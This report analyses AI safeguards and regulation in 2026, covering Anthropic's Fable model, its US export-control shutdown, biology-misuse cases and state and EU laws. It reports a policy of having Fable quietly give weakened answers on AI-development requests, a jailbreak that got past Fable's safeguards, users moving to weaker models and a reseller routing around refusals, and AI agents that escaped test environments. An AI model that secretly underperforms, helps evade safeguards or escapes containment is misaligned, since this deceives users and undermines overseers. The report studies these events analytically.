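Fable's safeguards drew complaints as soon as it was released. The pharmaphorum article *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers because the safeguards rerouted questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy."

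The angriest reaction was to a much smaller restriction. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics found the restriction in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document. When someone asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, Fable would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

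Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling." Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. By the next day Anthropic had apologized and said it would make the restriction visible.

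Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for attackers to learn how to avoid it, because they can't tell when they have triggered it. But honest users can't tell either, so they have to wonder whether any disappointing answer was deliberate. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

The backlash against the restriction on AI research was large relative to the number of requests blocked. The restriction affected few people, but many of them had large audiences and some competed with Anthropic. Just over a week earlier, the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. That may have made it keener to end the argument quickly, though Goldman does not report that the filing had this effect.

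Anthropic made a larger concession on record-keeping. In September it said customers had given it feedback on its 30-day rule, and announced a replacement developed with more than 100 of them. Each customer will store the records in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's software can check them automatically. By default, the customer's staff will do any human review.

The new system was not ready, so Anthropic temporarily let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic keeping any records. If the new system works as described, customers will get more privacy with little loss of safety. Until then, Anthropic is less able to spot misuse spread over many requests. Anthropic was stricter with Mythos 5.2, where the temporary exception covers only certain computer security customers who already had a no-records arrangement.

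### Five research projects with an unclear purpose

Records of past requests matter because dangerous biology research rarely looks dangerous from a single request. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support a biological weapon. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check the details.

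- Someone asked for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The scientists appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The classifier blocked these requests.
- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because the classifiers on stronger models blocked such work, the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest, which Anthropic thinks provided mostly clerical help.
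- A customer of an unauthorized reseller had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application about how relatives of smallpox evade the immune system. It took about an hour. The classifier allowed it, partly because the project aimed to weaken the virus.
- A researcher built a collection of animal venom toxins and software to improve them. The stated goal was new painkillers and other medicines, but some of the toxins can paralyze.
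- A researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research program and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic had designed the classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so they did little to hinder the two toxin projects. They blocked one of the five projects, pushed another onto weaker models and let three largely proceed. Headlines such as The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* could give readers a more reassuring impression than these results do.

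Anthropic was concerned about these scientists mostly because of the combination of sensitive subjects, links to governments and efforts to hide. The scientists were in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and reached it through resellers, disguised connections or false accounts. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that these facts do not show whether the work was connected to a weapons program. All the pathogens are current public health threats, and the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. Secrecy can be a sign of a weapons program, but the scientists may simply have wanted the best available tools. Another expert, who asked not to be named, made the same point about getting around Anthropic's regional blocks.

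Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Anthropic said some had notable dual-use potential but did not say how many, so 35 is not a count of suspected weapons projects.

None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, so they can't show how well the broad block works. But the smallpox-related application shows a weakness of fallbacks. Opus 5 drafted it, and by August Fable was sending its blocked biology requests to Opus 5. A fallback denies the user only the stronger model's extra ability. If the weaker model is good enough for a dangerous project, its own safeguards have to stop the user.

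Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't reliably recognize a user's purpose in advanced biology, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its best capabilities in that field. The cases support the first claim better than the second. The users involved were working scientists, some at credible institutions, and many could probably have passed a simple identity check. Excluding them would require judging their governments or employers, and would probably exclude many honest scientists too.

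MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the danger from Mythos 5.1, encouraged the company to arrange independent risk assessments and develop new tests with third parties. Without these, customers and the public have to trust the company's judgment that the blocks are both necessary and sufficient.

### When a rival will answer

The chikungunya case shows how easily users can turn to a more permissive rival. The scientists' request came through an unauthorized platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its developer knew these users disliked Claude's refusals, so the platform sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. The developer later added an automatic test that failed if Claude received a request it would normally reject. Claude wrote much of this code, after the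 developer presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

Gounder points out that Anthropic did not name the competitor's model or say whether it answered. The block still denied the scientists some help if that model was much weaker than Claude, but if it was nearly as good, the main effect was that Anthropic lost a customer it did not want.

The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's computer security skills by training on its answers. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt, and Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A developer therefore also has to protect its older models, or users will go back to them.

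Legitimate customers can leave too, and they may now have more reason to. The scientific research test on which Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% gives a rough idea of the alternatives. In September, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%, so a biologist whom Anthropic sent to Opus 5 still got a model that did better on this test than the OpenAI one. In the comparison published with version 5.2, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%, below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 64.8%.

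These are Anthropic's figures, and the test covers more than biology. OpenAI and Google may also block some of the same requests. Still, the figures suggest that the restriction lost Anthropic little business while it had a large lead, because even its second-best model could compete with rivals' models. Now that rivals have caught up with that model, a blocked customer gives up more by staying with Anthropic.

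OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival goes without them, while Anthropic's commits it to keep its protections against biological weapons whatever rivals do. So far neither company has publicly dropped its biology safeguards because of competition, and Anthropic continued to require vetting for professional biology use through two new releases.

Six months is a short test, and it was an easy one for Anthropic because its revenue was growing about twelvefold a year. A company with falling sales might decide differently. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for finding and publishing the five cases but called it "more serious bad news" that no US policy requires developers to check their models for such dangers. No US law required Anthropic to build the classifier that caught the chikungunya request either, so competitors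 can choose to build weaker ones. Some of Anthropic's would-be users have already looked for those competitors.

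## What happened when governments restricted AI

On June 12, 2026, the US government used only a letter to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, three days after their release. It let them return 18 days later, once Anthropic had tightened a safeguard and promised to cooperate more closely. The AI laws that the European Union and several American states have passed will probably last longer, but they mostly require developers to assess and disclose risks. The fines in the state laws are also tiny compared with the companies' revenue.

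### A voluntary policy, then an order

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. His executive order of June 2 asks agencies to design a process through which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gives no one the authority to require a license.

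Even this order was contentious inside the administration. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump had planned to sign a draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because the adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. BGR calls the final order a scaled-back version of the draft, but Lennett, in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), calls the two nearly identical.

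Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. It had tested Fable's safeguards with American and British government experts, and a person close to the company said the US government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Two days later, on Thursday evening, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past one of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to withdraw the model, with no details of the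 threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on it needed a license before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m. Fable was unavailable, though customers could still use older models such as Opus 4.8.

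Lutnick's access restriction was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could comply only by cutting off Americans too. A developer that already knew who its users were could have kept serving some of them. Wybitul's proposed identity checks could provide that information if they covered nationality, but nobody could have checked all of Anthropic's customers in one evening.

Business customers had a similar problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies that had built the models into their own software to find out which foreign employees could use the models through that software, in case access returned with conditions.

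### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick's letter gave the government's main reason, which was that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The government may also have had a more specific worry. It suspected that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

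Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. In a post quoted by Reece (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" after the company declined to fix the problem. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix or pause the model.

Anthropic thought the report described something minor. The bypass had led Fable to point out some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model the company tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

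Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no extra help. But that doesn't show the safeguard would have blocked a more dangerous request. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled experts. Fable is the same model with more safeguards. An official who learned that outsiders had got past one of those safeguards within two days could reasonably worry about the others.

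Anthropic replied that it had expected minor failures. It sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a buffer around the dangerous ones, and it said the bypass had worked only on requests in this buffer. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

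The public evidence about the bypass favors Anthropic, but the government's wider case is hard to judge. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. If a Chinese group did obtain Mythos 5, a better classifier on Fable would not have solved that problem.

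### How the order ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and trained a new classifier with the government's help. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

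In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on rules for releasing future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department can restore the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

The new classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which are among the most common uses of Fable. If weaker models could do everything the bypass made possible, the classifier was a bad trade by Anderljung and Hazell's formula, because it blocked useful work while preventing almost no harm. Anthropic still benefited because it got its product back.

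Officials had little reason to care about the false positives, since people seldom blame regulators for what they block. But by September, Anthropic was letting ordinary customers use Fable 5.1 to search for software flaws, though not to develop exploits. This permitted much of what the government had objected to in June. Either the June fix was stricter than necessary or Anthropic had become better at distinguishing searches for flaws from exploit development.

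Neither side has published an estimate of what the shutdown cost. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $185 million a day in the following quarter. If the two models would have brought in a tenth of that, the 18-day shutdown cost about $330 million, minus what customers spent on older models instead. The forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by May 21, 2027 from about 88% to about 78%, mainly because Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product. Revenue grew quickly afterward, so the damage does not seem to have lasted.

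The episode weakens the argument that no state will restrict valuable AI while rivals continue. The United States halted the best product of one of its own leading companies while competitors went on selling theirs. But the government itself lost very little by doing this, and it lifted the restriction after less than three weeks. Keeping a whole industry's best models off the market for years would be far more expensive, and the June shutdown offers little evidence about whether any government would do it.

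The order may also have made the next one less effective by giving foreign customers a reason to leave American models. The US government can't switch off a model that a French company runs in France, for example. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. Foreign customers may gradually switch to models from their own countries, according to Fortune (2026), much as the old export controls on encryption helped foreign software companies.

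### A power with an uncertain legal basis

Export law usually covers things a foreigner receives, such as a machine or a blueprint. Someone who uses Fable receives only its answers, while the model stays on computers Anthropic controls or rents. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the government had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it.

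The government could reply that a foreign company can train a copy on a model's answers, as Anthropic has complained. But the essay notes that people can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version they run, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It concludes that the order's legal basis was novel and uncertain. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, which left the court less reason to settle the question.

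Members of Congress objected mainly to the process. A letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), raised questions about what the order meant for other AI companies. Kessler said other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making important policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

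Kessler also told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in Trump's executive order. The review is therefore nominally voluntary, but companies that refuse it risk action by the bureau. One person familiar with the matter described this to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime."

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the night of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent and fair process. But it objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow jailbreak, arguing that this standard, if applied generally, would stop nearly all new models.

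Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It would measure how much more the jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first measure if weaker models could match it. With such a scale, both sides would have known what to test, though it would not have settled whether to trust Anthropic's tests.

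### OpenAI's limited release

Two weeks after it intervened with Anthropic, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said the government acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

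OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's own standards did not require this limit. The strongest version, Sol, had found flaws in web browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack, so OpenAI judged that it fell short of the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

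OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

OpenAI's delay was a little shorter than Anthropic's shutdown and much less disruptive, since a restriction before launch only postpones a benefit, while a recall breaks things customers have already built. Reviewing models before release therefore does less damage than recalling them, provided the reviewers work quickly and know what to look for. Officials had seen Fable before its release, so they evidently either missed something or changed their minds about how much risk to accept.

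The main complaint about these reviews is that their rules are not public. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report critics' concern that a system without published criteria or a way to appeal would let the government favor some companies over others. The administration met the August 1 deadline for the framework Trump had ordered but would not disclose its contents, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It had still not published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

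There is good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since a published test of hacking skill could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to do badly on it. That doesn't explain hiding how companies enter the process or how they can contest a decision. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that big companies had read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out. Leaving them out is odd, because an open-weight model can't be recalled as Fable was.

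The executive order also covers models based only on their hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI does have separate voluntary agreements with major developers to test for biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). After Anthropic described the five suspicious biology projects in September, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported growing calls to replace such voluntary arrangements with government review.

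### Laws in Europe and the states

An expert quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* says no federal law clearly requires an American developer to submit a model for review. The European Union and three American states have passed their own laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state laws.

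| Law | Kind of rule | What it requires | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned practices | Use ban | Nobody may use AI for certain purposes, such as social scoring | February 2025 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Disclosure, plus a duty to reduce risk | Documentation from all developers, with some exceptions for open models; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most powerful models | August 2025 |
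| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Disclosure, plus audits | Rules similar to California's, and yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

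The European bans apply to purposes, as does the general purpose criterion in the chemical weapons treaty. For example, an employer may not use AI to read its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may build a face-recognition database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. A company that sells a general-purpose model loses little from these rules because few of its customers want it for these uses. The bans are good evidence that legislators can adopt narrow limits on use, but they don't deal with biological weapons or hacking, which were already crimes.

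The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that sold a model with dangerous biological abilities and no safeguards could be breaking the law. Legislators largely left developers and regulators to decide which safeguards are good enough. This makes the rules easier to update than a list of questions models may not answer, but harder to enforce, because a developer can dispute what counts as a reasonable precaution.

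None of the three state laws requires a developer to block any particular use, and a company could comply while publishing a weak safety framework. But California can fine a company that breaks its published promises. Anthropic and OpenAI had already written such frameworks voluntarily, and the law makes it riskier to ignore them quietly. A company that finds a promise too expensive can still rewrite it publicly.

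California's fines are at most $1 million per violation, and New York's are at most $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fines alone would not deter a company from releasing a profitable model, though it might care more about bad publicity or lawsuits that cite the violation.

European regulators can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more, for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The maximum fine for using AI for a banned practice is 7%, or €35 million if that is more. At Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $81 billion, a 3% fine would be about $2.4 billion. An actual fine would be smaller for now, because the law uses the previous year's revenue and the company has grown quickly.

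Regulators in Europe can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Regulators have had this power only since August 2026, and it probably worries developers more than the fine does. After AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI escaped test environments and hacked other systems, the European Commission planned to open its first formal investigations of the two companies as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Those cases concern how the companies run their own tests, so they may reveal little about how Europe would treat a model that helped a customer do harm.

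The Trump administration is trying to override state AI laws. Trump signed an order with that aim in December 2025, according to Lathrop GPM (2026), and in March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override the laws by statute. Congress had not done so when Trump signed the June order. Developers might welcome a federal law that replaced several sets of state rules with one. Its effect on AI safety would depend on whether the federal rules were at least as strong as the state rules.

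### When a government wanted fewer limits

The US government has also punished a company for restricting the use of its AI. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist, according to Reuters. In June, two days after the export order, Defense Department head Pete Hegseth was still celebrating, writing in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the department had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever."

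Anthropic's terms banned two uses of Claude and left the military free to use it for everything else. A ban this narrow usually costs the seller little, but here the buyer was the government, which could punish a refusal in ways that an ordinary customer could not. Anthropic could afford to refuse because its revenue kept growing quickly anyway. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts would have found refusing much harder.

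Some people suspected that the June order continued this quarrel. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Sacks denied it and wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technology. Reece thought the mistrust must have had some influence. There is no direct evidence that the dispute caused the order, and the limits on OpenAI two weeks later suggest that officials were worried about the models themselves. On June 19 Trump told an interviewer that Anthropic might have been a threat to national security a week earlier but no longer was (Burg, 2026, *Trump Says He No Longer Views Anthropic as National Security Threat*).

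The government first wanted fewer limits on Claude and then wanted more, but in both disputes it was trying to keep a powerful tool for itself and away from its enemies, as the recognized nuclear powers did with their weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons would bind governments' own armies, so it will probably be harder to adopt than a ban on helping terrorists make pathogens.

### Proposals for agreed limits

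In late 2026, some of the people who would have to obey broader limits began proposing them. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that AI companies agree to limit development by capping how far their models may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the companies could raise the cap over time, but only after showing that their safeguards were adequate for the next level.

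Enforcing such a limit requires measuring how capable a model is. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could train a model that was mediocre at predicting text but excellent at hacking. The limit would also have to apply to developers in China and elsewhere, unless export controls on chips keep them far enough behind.

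The British government has proposed a vaguer agreement that more countries might sign. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact." According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. It would resemble the American state laws more than a ban. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain is asking other countries to agree to principles it has not yet required its own developers to follow.

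## How long a restriction holds as AI gets cheaper

A restriction on a dangerous AI ability protects people only while attackers can't get the same ability elsewhere. The price of using AI at a given level of skill has been falling about 13-fold a year, and the best model that anyone can download is about three months behind the best commercial one. Most restrictions will therefore delay attackers by months or a few years. That delay is much more useful if people spend it building other defenses.

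### Two kinds of target

The most advanced models keep getting more expensive. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, put the reported cost of training GPT-4, then the most capable language model, at about $63 million. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Some of that presumably pays for serving customers, but few organizations could afford to compete.

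The cost of matching an older model, by contrast, falls as engineers find more efficient methods and chips improve. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this should change how governments think about restrictions. She distinguishes two kinds of target.

A frontier target covers whatever the most advanced models can do at the time. A treaty on who may build the largest models would have a frontier target, and inspectors could concentrate on a few enormous data centers. A fixed-capability target covers a set level of ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. A model with that ability stays just as dangerous after better models appear, and more people can afford one every year.

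Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium and less enrichment each year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The rules would become both more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, but Toner says an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

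### The adaptation buffer

Toner still sees value in delay. A few companies reach each new ability first, so everyone else can learn what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. She calls the time available to prepare an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available.

Governments could use the buffer to prepare for AI-assisted hacking by helping power and water companies rework their security and by planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Software companies could build the newest AI into defensive products before attackers have anything as good. Toner suggests preparing for biological attacks with DNA screening, stockpiles of protective equipment, better outbreak detection, and vaccines that work against many viruses. She is not an expert in either field and offers these measures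 as examples. Most of them would also help against ordinary hackers and natural pandemics.

One way to lengthen the buffer is to delay the spread of the ability, for instance by keeping the most advanced models private for a while. The other is to notice the danger sooner, which is a reason to run uplift trials. When Toner wrote, OpenAI had already said its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, so she concluded that this buffer had begun. The laboratory trial in Massachusetts later found little measurable benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. The warning may have been early, but an early warning does little harm if most of the preparations are useful anyway.

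Some people hope that the best models will always be able to defend against weaker ones, for example by designing a vaccine against a virus that an older model helped to create. Toner expects this to work to some extent in some cases. But people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine, and a better model may not speed up those steps much.

### The case for nonproliferation

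Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) propose to keep dangerous models away from malicious people indefinitely. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief. As Toner describes it, their plan has three parts:

- Compute security: governments track where advanced chips are, so that they can stop them from reaching the wrong people.
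- Information security: developers lock down the parameters of any model that could do great harm.
- AI safeguards: developers build in technical measures that make a model less likely to help an attacker.

The argument for such a plan starts from premises that Toner accepts: advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, enough people want to carry them out that some will try, society can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. If these premises are true, waiting for defenses to catch up is risky.

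The three parts also depend on each other. Safeguards are of little use if a thief can copy the model and remove them. In tests for SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of OpenAI's model rarely refused requests about evading DNA screening when its separate classifiers were off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request even with the classifiers off. A thief who stole the early version would have had a dangerous model with almost no protection in this area, and one who stole the later version could probably retrain it to stop refusing.

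Toner mainly disagrees about how long such controls can last. She is open to all three parts as ways to gain time, but thinks permanent nonproliferation would require monitoring a growing number of ordinary computers and would fail anyway. She has also found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders a head start, which is close to her own position.

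The difference matters most if defenses take a long time to build. Suppose preparing for engineered pandemics takes ten years, but AI that can help cause one spreads in two years. Toner's approach would then leave eight years of danger. To prevent that, nonproliferation would have to hold for all eight years while the cost of evading it kept falling. Toner admits that adaptation could fail, especially if several threats arrive at once. A new technique might also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

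### How fast the cost falls

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of math, science and games. That price fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, more than 700 times cheaper.

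The price of a new level of performance falls fastest at first, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of using a model falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one math test and a 3.23-fold fall on another. Estimates of how quickly models get cheaper to train are rougher. The title of a forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a 60-fold yearly fall. A commenter calculated 16- to 26-fold from some of the post's data, and thought that even this overstated the progress.

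Suppose a dangerous ability costs $100 million to reach today. The table shows what it would cost later at three of these rates.

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $20 million | $4 million | $800,000 |
| 13-fold | $7.7 million | $590,000 | $46,000 |
| 26-fold | $3.8 million | $150,000 | $5,700 |

At the 13-fold rate, a project for a large company becomes affordable to a small business in two years and to many individuals in three. But the calculation makes several assumptions:

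- Training gets cheaper as quickly as use does. Roodman and Bye measured only the price of use.
- The rate stays constant. If it slows as they found, the cost will fall faster than the table shows at first and more slowly later.
- Dangerous abilities get cheaper at the same rate as test scores in math, science and games.
- Outsiders learn the efficient methods. Leading companies keep many of theirs secret, so a newcomer might pay far more.
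- Money is the main obstacle. A group that wants to train a model also needs engineers, data and chips, and it still has to carry out the attack.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Most attackers will never need to train a model, because they can download one that somebody else has paid for. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models with commercial ones on a general index of ability. It measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available commercial model had scored at least as well. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Several major open releases since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out.

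By this measure, Fable 5's lead in general ability over open-weight models lasted about five months. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher, became available for download on November 4. Kimi may not be as good at biology, however, so Anthropic's restrictions there may still withhold help that attackers can't get elsewhere.

The lag is longer in computer security. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October. That model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of security skills. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April, scored 165. So those defenders had a better tool than any attacker could download for at least six months, although some of the scores come from only a few tests.

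In July, a British and American government assessment of cyber capabilities found a larger gap. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). One of the tests asked models to turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its release, so a general index can make a dangerous ability look more widespread than it is.

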